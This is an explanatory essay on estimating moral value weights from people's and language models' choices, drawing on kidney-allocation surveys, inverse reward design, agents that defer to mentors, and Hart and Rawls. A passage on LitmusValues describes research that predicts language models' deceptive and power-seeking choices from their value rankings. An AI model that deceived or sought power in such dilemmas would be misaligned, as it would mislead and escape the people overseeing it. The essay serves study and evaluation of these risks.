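We can use these scores to check the additive rule. Adding to a total multiplies the score, so if age has a constant weight, the last column should be the same in every row. The figures are fairly close, so a single weight on age would describe these judgements quite well. But the survey used only two ages, so it doesn't show where between 30 and 70 the difference arises.

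The scores reflect how often people would choose one patient over another, not how much more valuable one transplant is. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank alcohol has a score more than four times as high as the same patient with past cancer, so about 81 per cent of people would choose the healthy patient. If everyone thought past cancer mattered only slightly, nearly everyone would still choose the healthy patient, and the ratio would be far larger. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues never let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

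The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of an exchange. About 62 per cent of patients found a match, with or without the scores. With the scores, the highest-scoring type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. The researchers then replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, keeping the order the same, and the results hardly changed.

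The sizes of the weights could still change how a particular tie is broken. Suppose one set of swaps helps a patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind, while another helps two of the second kind. With the original weights, the first set wins by 1.003 to 0.472, but with the nearly equal weights, the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993. Ties like this had little effect in the simulations, so the public's ranking was necessary for the exchange but its weights mostly were not. The weights would be necessary for a policy that let one young patient outweigh two older ones, but the survey included no such choice.

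### The same question on another day

The survey also questioned each person only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients a day on ten days over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up every day, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those who had answered too few questions.

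When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people almost always gave the same answer again. In the second study, participants disagreed with each other on three of the six pairs, and on those pairs they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, in one case an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. They also changed their minds more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals, as the logit model predicts for someone with fixed weights and some random error.

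Boerstler and colleagues think that people's weights, or their whole way of deciding, may also change from day to day. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers on each day and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different days | 81% agreement | 80% agreement |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
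| An invented person who applies one rule without error | 88% | 89% |

Because 60 answers aren't enough to pin down a model, even a perfectly consistent person's models would disagree about 12 per cent of the time, as the last row shows. Real people's models disagreed more, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide. But the models of someone with fixed weights who made random errors would also disagree more than 12 per cent of the time. The fair comparison would be with someone who has fixed weights and makes about as many errors as the participants did.

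People agreed with their own models from other days only about six percentage points more than with other people's models. The gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because the researchers fitted the other people's models (second row) to all of each person's days, which made those models less noisy.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether changes in people's moral judgements reflect changed views or random error. Its participants judged kidney patients described by eight features, over five sessions. If the changes are random, a hospital can pool answers from several days to get a better estimate of people's values. But if someone has changed her mind about whether a patient's drinking should count, pooling would include answers that no longer reflect her view.

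Instability also makes it harder to choose good questions. The camera board's clerk would learn most from close calls such as Scheme F, but people's answers also vary most on those questions. A hospital could reasonably survey people once about lopsided choices, but it should ask about close ones more than once.

### How people say they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between kidney patients. The researchers described five ways of deciding, and many participants said that giving each feature a weight and adding up came closest to what they did. But when asked for the weights, they could say only which features mattered more.

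Their reasons often didn't fit an additive rule:

- Ten of the 20 used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, having heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.
- Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many.
- Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young.
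- One put more weight on waiting time in one comparison than in another, because the patients were more alike in other ways.

Several people also ignored small differences. One participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time and chose the patient who would gain more years of life. A rule like this can produce circular preferences, even though it sounds sensible. This can happen when someone favours whoever has waited longer, unless the difference is two years or less, in which case she favours whoever would gain more life.

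| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 20 |
| Bea | 3 | 15 |
| Cat | 5 | 10 |

She chooses Ann over Bea and Bea over Cat, because each pair differs by only two years of waiting, but she chooses Cat over Ann, because they differ by four. No system that gives each patient a score, additive or not, can reproduce all three choices. If a hospital fits scores to her answers, it will have to overrule one of them.

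Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their decisions. Some of these participants had found a reason they hadn't thought of before, so they weren't necessarily answering at random.

People's accounts of their own decisions aren't conclusive, and many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. An additive rule may still predict most of their choices, for the reasons Dawes gave. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, letting the additive model use each patient's actual figures, as well as the differences between patients, barely improved the fit. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same kidney data and simulated people who follow rules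 closer to those in the interviews. One of these rules takes the logarithm of the years of life gained, so that going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

Simulations can show how much a wrong rule reduces predictive accuracy, because the researcher knows the right one. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) fitted additive rules to simulated people. The predictions became less accurate as the people used more interactions between features, or more features that the learner couldn't see.

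The simulations also tested *active learning*, in which a program picks each new question to be as informative as possible. It helped when the simulated people's judgements were steady and roughly additive. But when a simulated person weighing ten features changed their weights after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its earlier questions to suit the old weights.

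### Ranking the values of a language model

Programmers can also train a model on moral verdicts without estimating the weight of each value. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the Delphi experiment used 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated Americans. Language models now give moral verdicts too, so researchers can use a model's answers to infer how it weighs competing values.

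LitmusValues, the method in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), ranks 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from the choices a model makes in dilemmas about risky situations. Each dilemma has two possible actions, labelled with the values they serve. When the model chooses an action, the method counts that action's values as winning a match against the other action's values.

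The ranking comes from *Elo ratings*, which chess players use. Suppose privacy has a rating of 1,550 and truthfulness 1,500. The formula gives privacy a 57 per cent chance of winning their next match. If truthfulness wins instead, points move from privacy to truthfulness, and the less likely the win was, the more points move. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, updated one match at a time. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies the method to 10,399 dilemmas and repeats the calculation on random samples of the matches so that the ranking doesn't depend on a few of them.

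LitmusValues found that models generally rated privacy high and creativity low. The ratings ignore how much of each value is at stake, so they don't show that a model would give up a lot of creativity for a little privacy. If a model weighs a point of privacy and a point of creativity equally, but the dilemmas typically set six points of privacy against two of creativity, privacy will win nearly every match. The rating is therefore closer to a swing weight than to a fixed trade-off rate, and it may change if new dilemmas have different stakes.

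An action can also serve several values at once, as the ruling in *Keeble* may have done. Choosing that action counts as a win for every value it serves, even if only one of them affected the choice. The priorities differed between dilemmas that affected people and those that affected other AI systems, so one overall ranking may not describe either group well.

Another way to choose the dilemmas is to start from a theory of which values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with opposed values facing each other. This gives 12 pairs, such as power against universalism. These pairs are easier to justify than ones a dilemma writer thought up, but they couldn't produce a ranking of all ten values. Power is paired only with universalism and benevolence, and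 tradition only with values such as stimulation. Because no chain of comparisons connects power with tradition, we could raise the ratings of power and every value connected to it by the same amount without changing the predictions for any of the 12 pairs.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether a single utility function could account for a language model's choices across many scenarios. The researchers used a *Thurstonian* model, a random-utility model like the one for the driverless car. According to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the fitted utilities matched the choices better in larger language models.

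This is evidence that the answers of large models aren't just a jumble of repeated opinions. But a coherent ranking of outcomes doesn't imply constant weights on values, just as the town's consistent purchases didn't reveal how many street lights it would accept in exchange for a patrol. The ranking also doesn't show that the model would act on it outside a questionnaire.

### Do the rankings predict behaviour?

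The most important claim for LitmusValues is that its values predict risky behaviour. The dilemmas are also labelled for risks such as deception and power-seeking. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* reports that a model's values, including innocent-looking ones such as care, predict how often it chooses risky actions in these dilemmas and how it behaves on HarmBench, a separate test that played no part in ranking the values.

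The first result follows partly from how the data were labelled. Each choice a model makes counts towards both its value scores and its risk scores, so if many deceptive actions in the collection also show care, any model that picks them will score high on both. The HarmBench result is better evidence because it uses different questions. But careful training may change both a model's value ranking and its behaviour without either causing the other. Also, with 16 values tested, an average of 0.8 would pass a 5 per cent test by chance even if none were related to behaviour. A stronger test would use the values to forecast the behaviour of models released later, as McFadden's team made forecasts for a railway before it opened.

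If the ranking predicts well, it could still be a useful warning sign. A developer who saw care rise and honesty fall in the ranking between two versions of a model would have a reason to test the new one for deception, whether or not the ratings measured anything like weights.

### When the answers change with the question

A language model can agree with people about which option is better but misrepresent how strongly they prefer it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Takemoto that gave models the Moral Machine dilemmas. Larger models came close to the public's overall preferences but exaggerated them, giving almost all-or-nothing answers where people's answers were graded.

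In the logit model, this could happen if the weights stayed in proportion and only the consistency of the answers changed. Suppose 60 per cent of people would spare the pedestrians in one dilemma and 70 per cent in another. If we make the answers five times as consistent, the figures become 88 and 99 per cent. The minorities shrink to 12 and 1 per cent, even if their members simply had different values, like the judges whose votes we pooled.

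The form of the question matters too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 20 dilemmas to separate a model's verdict from other possible influences on its answer, such as the word "yes" or "no" and the position of the options. To see why this is necessary, suppose we ask a model about a camera scheme with a total of 0.5. The model should approve the scheme 62 per cent of the time, but it also leans towards the word "no" by one point.

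| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance that the answer favours approval |
|---|---|---|
| Should the board approve the scheme? | 38% | 38% |
| Should the board refuse the scheme? | 18% | 82% |

Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model puts too much weight on privacy to approve. A researcher who asks both ways can detect the model's bias and subtract it.

Other changes in a model's judgements are harder to subtract, because it isn't clear which judgement is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models what would be morally right, what people would do, and what the model itself would decide, in dilemmas such as whether to report someone close to you. The answers to the three questions differed, and the models favoured reporting more when the offence was serious and less when the relationship was close. *Agentic Large Language Models*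 reports that giving a model a persona or framing the dilemma differently also shifts its judgements.

People's answers would also differ across those three questions, so the differences in a model's answers aren't necessarily errors. But a ranking of a model's values needs to be labelled with the question that produced it. A company that wants to know how its model will advise customers should test the model with the company's own instructions and with questions like the ones its customers ask, because a ranking from bare multiple-choice dilemmas may not apply in that setting.

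### Weights in the data used for training

Some of a language model's priorities come from the people who helped train it. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* that gives higher scores to the preferred answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole answers, so it gives each answer a single score and doesn't show how much of it comes from honesty, kindness or caution.

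An analyst could try to recover those weights by grading every answer on each value and fitting an additive rule to the raters' choices, but would face all the earlier problems. For example, if the more honest answers were also longer, the analyst couldn't tell from the choices whether raters were rewarding honesty or length.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) tries a similar approach on moral dilemmas. A language model first proposed ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and adherence to tradition. The researchers then fitted a preference model to the choices of 450 people, who judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. The method expresses its inferences in ordinary language that people can edit.

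That gives people a way to correct an inference that their choices alone would not contradict. Someone who reads that she values tradition may reply that she was thinking of her grandmother's feelings, which might be counted as social harmony under the ten dimensions. Her correction is new evidence, though it depends on her knowing why she chose as she did. The kidney interviews suggest that people can often give their reasons and rank them, but can't put exact numbers on them.

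## Deciding a case that the record does not cover

The camera board's clerk will often have to advise on new schemes while the weights are still uncertain. For now she leaves out the rejection of Scheme G, which no weights could reconcile with the other four decisions. The advice she can base on those four depends on how the new scheme differs from the old ones.

If the case only combines familiar features in a new way, she can check it against the feasible weights, as she did when she found that the board should approve E and could either approve or reject F.

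When a new case has a feature outside the range of past cases, the record supports some conclusions much better than others. No past scheme had a privacy loss above 6. A scheme with a safety gain of 3, a privacy loss of 9 and a cost of 2 is worse than Scheme B on every score, so the board should reject it. This conclusion assumes only that extra privacy loss never counts in a scheme's favour. If the safety gain were 10 instead of 3, the answer would depend partly on whether the ninth point of privacy loss counts as much as the second.

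A new case may also be the first in which two values conflict with no others involved. The board has never voted on privacy against cost alone, but it would have to if a company offered it software that blurs bystanders. If the software reduces the privacy loss by two points and adds one point of cost, it is worth buying under all the feasible weights. If it reduces the privacy loss by only one point for the same cost, whether it is worth buying depends on which of the feasible weights the board uses.

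The record is least useful for weighing a value that none of its cases involved. Suppose two new schemes would place cameras behind the police station, where they might expose officers who mistreat people under arrest. The clerk scores each scheme 3 for exposing misconduct and calls the unknown weight of each point *c*. Her old schemes all score zero on this value, so every figure for *c* fits the record equally well.

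| Scheme | Other scores | Total without the new value | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | same as E | 0.67 to 4.62 | adds 3c |
| K | same as B | −4.78 to 0 | adds 3c |

J would pass even if the board ignored the value of exposing misconduct, so the board should approve J if that value counts in favour of a camera. K would fail without it, so the outcome depends on its weight, c. The board should reject K if c is zero, and if c is above 1.6 it should approve K whatever the other weights are. The record therefore settles the outcome only when the new value favours the side that is already winning. Even then, the clerk has to decide which side the new value favours, because she can't learn that from the old votes.

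### Deciding only where the weights agree

The clerk could advise only when every feasible set of weights leads to the same decision, and return all other cases to the members. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) describes this as the conservative approach. She would recommend approving E and J, and offer no view on F or K.

Her advice would never conflict with any weights that fit the record. But it would still rely on the additive rule and, for E, on straight lines. Declining to advise isn't neutral either, because the police station yard has no cameras until the board approves some, so each month of delay has the same effect as a rejection.

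### Choosing the smallest worst-case regret

When the board has to vote and can't learn anything more, the clerk could look for the decision that would be least bad if she is wrong about the weights. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the *regret* of a decision as the value lost by not choosing the best option. The method finds each decision's largest regret across the possible weights and picks the decision with the smallest one.

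Approving F is a mistake if the total is below zero, and rejecting F is a mistake if the total is above zero. The table gives the worst case for each decision, first in points of safety and then in points of privacy.

| Scale | Largest regret from approving F | Largest regret from rejecting F | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of safety fixed at 1 | 3.22 | 2.46 | reject |
| Weight of privacy fixed at 1 | 2.23 | 4.53 | approve |

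The answer changes with the scale, as it did when the clerk tried to pick weights from the centre of the region. To measure in points of privacy, we divide each total by the weight of privacy. That makes mistakes look larger where privacy has a low weight, which is where F deserves approval. Minimising regret is therefore most useful when the options have a natural common unit, such as lives or pounds.

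A value whose weight has no upper limit causes a worse problem. If c could be any positive number, rejecting K could be an arbitrarily bad mistake, so the method would always approve K. The clerk would have to cap c, and her choice of cap would decide the case. The method recommends approving K if the cap is above 1.6 and rejecting it if the cap is below 1.6.

*UCP-Networks* (2013) treats minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, as reasonable when we have no information about which weights are more likely. It also uses regret to choose questions, while allowing for the burden they put on the person answering. In *RIGA* (2023), a program keeps asking questions until the smallest worst-case regret falls below a set tolerance. If that regret reaches zero, the chosen option is best under every remaining set of weights.

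### Asking the most informative question

A question is good if each possible answer would rule out a large part of the feasible region. E is a poor question because the clerk already knows the answer under the straight-line rule. F is a good question because approval would put the weight of privacy below 1, and rejection would put it above about 0.90.

The board needs to decide K, but its decision would reveal little about c, the weight of exposed misconduct. The other three scores leave so much uncertainty that approval would show only that c is above zero. The clerk could invent a scheme with smaller stakes that costs nothing, has no effect on safety, and involves one point of privacy loss and one point of exposed misconduct. If the members approved it, c would have to be above 0.54, and if they rejected it, below 1.44.

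In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used questions like these to find weights for allocating donated hearts. The kidney studies had asked which of two patients should receive a kidney. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends, so they asked people to compare the overall results of allocation systems, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, and equity. A computer then searched for the policy that would best achieve what people wanted.

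The method chooses each question to cut the feasible region near its centre, so that either answer removes a large part of it. Once the region is small, the method switches to a slower procedure that provably converges on the person's weights if they answer without error. Participants needed about 40 questions on average.

The method can be this quick because it assumes that each objective adds to an outcome's total value in proportion to its amount. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only assumption is that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people could require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, but none predicted people's choices better than the fitted weights did.

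The current US policy achieved 66 per cent of the best result possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95 per cent, as measured by the participants' combined weights. The computer was therefore good at optimising for those weights, but these scores can't show whether the weights were right.

The participants judged invented results, including some that no current policy could achieve, so that the weights could still apply when the available policies changed. The clerk should keep this in mind when choosing questions, because those that settle one month's agenda may leave the next month's undecided.

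### Treating stated weights as evidence

Sometimes a decision-maker has written down the weights with only familiar cases in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She tells it to arrive quickly and to keep off the grass where it can, but she doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that follows her instructions literally may drive into it.

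*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's stated weights as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose weights that produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

probability of stating these weights ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour they produce there)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at choosing weights, much as μ measured how consistently the board applied its own. The robot works backwards from this formula to the weights she might really hold. The places she had in mind contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Her instructions are therefore no evidence of how much weight she gives to lava.

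The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose each step costs one point, and the robot considers three possible weights for crossing a square of lava:

| Weight on lava | Short path across it (4 steps) | Long path around it (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A literal robot uses the middle weight of zero and crosses the lava. The cautious one goes around.

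Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In the easier versions, the robots had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder versions, they saw only 50 raw measurements per square and were given no way to recognise lava. In both, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. Both robots touched lava more often when the designer's software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The software could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it had to find weights on the raw measurements that explained behaviour based on the classified squares, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

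Another experiment tested features that had always gone together. The robot's two sensors agreed on every square in training, but on the test map one sensor classified some squares as grass and the other classified them as the target. Alice's weights might have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The camera board's clerks could have used the same approach when they disagreed about live viewing without recording.

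Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution. If the unfamiliar square held "a giant pot of gold", the robot would still go around it, because the figures in the table would be the same. Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. If the board treats refusal as zero and approves a scheme only when its worst possible total is above zero, it will refuse every scheme whose total is positive under some feasible weights and negative under others. K might then expose serious abuse, and the board would refuse it only because nobody had weighed abuse before.

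The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the available features can roughly express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards may differ from the set the designer can choose from. But at least one of the weightings the robot considers must come close to the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the main remedy for excessive caution. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a way to ask such questions for a simulated car that has to change lanes around other vehicles and obstacles. The program looks for a traffic situation in which the designer's answer would reveal the most about the true weights, often one where the current weights fail. The designer revises the weights for that situation, and the program treats each revision as further evidence. With simulated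 designers, the car's behaviour in new situations improved faster than it did without these questions.

However, the program can only propose situations from a set that someone has supplied. He and Dragan warn that if real roads differ drastically from that set, the car may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions from several environments with a penalty for actions whose value varies widely across the possible weights. The penalty keeps its robot cautious in situations the questions did not cover.

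### Noticing a new situation and asking for help

An agent can also hand control to a person when its experience is no longer a good guide. Many methods for deferring to experts compare how often the machine and the expert have been right. This works for familiar kinds of cases but not for new kinds, because neither has a success rate on them yet.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is pessimistic about novelty. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts by believing that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar actions are safe. It can't be confident about anything new, so its forecast drops in a novel situation. If the forecast falls to −1, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

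Suppose the agent normally expects a reward of 0.9 and believes the worst possible reward is −100. A 2 per cent chance of that loss lowers its forecast to about −1.1, so it calls the mentor. A board that used this approach would send a scheme to a public meeting if, judging from its past schemes, it couldn't rule out even a small chance of disaster.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn from the mentors even when it sees no danger. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on all but a shrinking share of steps. They also prove that events with a short enough description happen for the first time only when a mentor is in control, so if the mentors never do something dangerous of that kind, the agent won't either.

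These guarantees are strong, but they apply to an idealised agent that considers more models of the world than any real computer could. The agent may also need its mentors for a long time. On the schedule used in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, random handovers alone would still put a mentor in charge about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps.

The condition about short descriptions matters because every case is new in some way. "The first scheme that recognises faces" is short and describes something that might be important, while "the first scheme with 37 signatures, four cameras and a Tuesday hearing" is longer and probably describes nothing important. But length is only a rough guide, since "the first scheme from a supplier whose name begins with Q" is also short and probably unimportant.

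*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also lets an agent call a mentor, in settings where some mistakes cannot be undone. It proves that the agent can earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. It uses a measure of how similar two situations are, so someone still has to decide which similarities count.

### When the new decision makes law

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice already has a view about lava and only forgot to mention it. That is reasonable for lava, but it is less clear that the board members already have a hidden weight for exposing police misconduct.

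In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that lawmakers often have no settled view of cases they haven't imagined. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmakers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they decided that peace in the park mattered more than letting those in. They never compared peace with children's enjoyment of electric toy cars, so when a child brings one, their aim is, in Hart's term, indeterminate. Whoever decides the case has to choose between the two interests, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

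Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of rules their *open texture*. It arises because people can't foresee every combination of facts, so they can't decide in advance what they would want in each. He accepted that most cases are clear. If the law requires a utility company to charge a "fair rate", everyone can recognise an extortionate price, but an official has to choose a figure somewhere in the middle. Similarly, the board's feasible weights settle the lopsided schemes but not the close ones.

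He also explained why a fixed rule works better for some values than for others. Few circumstances change how we judge killing, so lawmakers can ban it in advance and list the exceptions. What counts as reasonable care varies much more. Stopping to look for traffic is usually a small sacrifice, but it may be a large one if the driver's passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. A rule that fixed the trade-off beforehand would settle such cases "in the dark".

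The clerk would ask the members about K under either Hart's view or that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but she would interpret their answer differently depending on which view she held. If the members already had a weight for exposing misconduct, their vote would be evidence of it, and a hurried vote might be an error. If they had none, the vote would create one. On Hart's view, a court in this position makes law, much as an official does under delegated powers, and later courts may have to follow it.

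Dworkin denied that judges have this freedom, because he thought the law's principles still bind them when its rules run out. The legal philosopher Shiner replies that Dworkin can't establish that Hart's judges are free of legal standards, though he thinks Hart's wording invited the criticism. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart's case for discretion was mainly about good policy and didn't depend on the nature of language. On that reading, a board could write a rule that covers every future camera, but it would be unwise to. I think this is the better reason for leaving K to the members. A clerk can always extend the old formula by setting c to zero, but nobody has authorised her to make that choice.

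### When a new verdict changes the old weights

Hart's judge adds to the law where earlier decisions left it open. A new case can also make people doubt decisions they had thought settled. The philosopher John Rawls described a method for resolving such doubts, which he called *reflective equilibrium*. We start with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where the two conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until they agree.

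According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted to start only from judgements that people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Even these are only "provisional fixed points". A *narrow* equilibrium smooths out irregularities in our first judgements. To reach a *wide* one, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, which may lead us to give up judgements we were sure of.

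Suppose the members consider E carefully and feel sure it is too intrusive, but the clerk points out that, with straight-line weights, decisions A to D commit them to approving it. They could change their minds about E. They could decide that intrusion counts for more once it passes four points, which would let them keep all four old decisions. Or they could conclude that approving A was a mistake.

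That last option affects Scheme G, which the clerk set aside because it conflicted with A. If she now puts G back and removes A, the weights fit again:

| Decision set aside | Weight of privacy | What the board should do with E |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.54 to 1.44 | approve |
| A | above 1.62 | reject |

So the outcome for E depends on which old vote was the mistake. The five decisions gave the clerk no basis for choosing between A and G, and the clerk left G out only because it was found last. The members' verdict on E gives them a reason to keep G and discard A.

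This looks like learning, because the members rejected G without thinking about E, and the same view of privacy explains both. One extra case is fairly weak support, but it is more than they would get from an exception written only for E. The philosopher Norman Daniels similarly said that a background theory in moral theory should draw support from judgements other than the ones it is meant to justify. If the members now give privacy more weight because they have learned that footage often leaks, that reason applies to A as much as to E, whereas a dislike of E's supplier would not.

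Revision turns into abandoning the record when no past decision could count against what the board wants to do now. If a board reset its weights after every vote, it would always be consistent with its latest decision, but its earlier decisions would not constrain it. The members could guard against this by stating openly that A was wrong and accepting the consequences, including deciding the next scheme like A differently. A court without the power to overrule A couldn't do this and would have to either distinguish it or follow it.

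The board can approve K without revising anything, by giving misconduct a weight of 2 and leaving the weights of privacy and cost unchanged. But if the members approve K because they think filming officers on duty is hardly an intrusion, they have changed how they measure privacy. The clerk would then have to check who was filmed in each of the old schemes.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that the same person could reach different equilibria, depending on where they start and which cases they consider first. Rawls accepted that there might be no unique result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Members who look at A first may assume it is right and find G too strict, while members who look at G first may find A too lenient.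 The clerk could show half of them A first and the other half G first, and see whether they still agree about which was the mistake.
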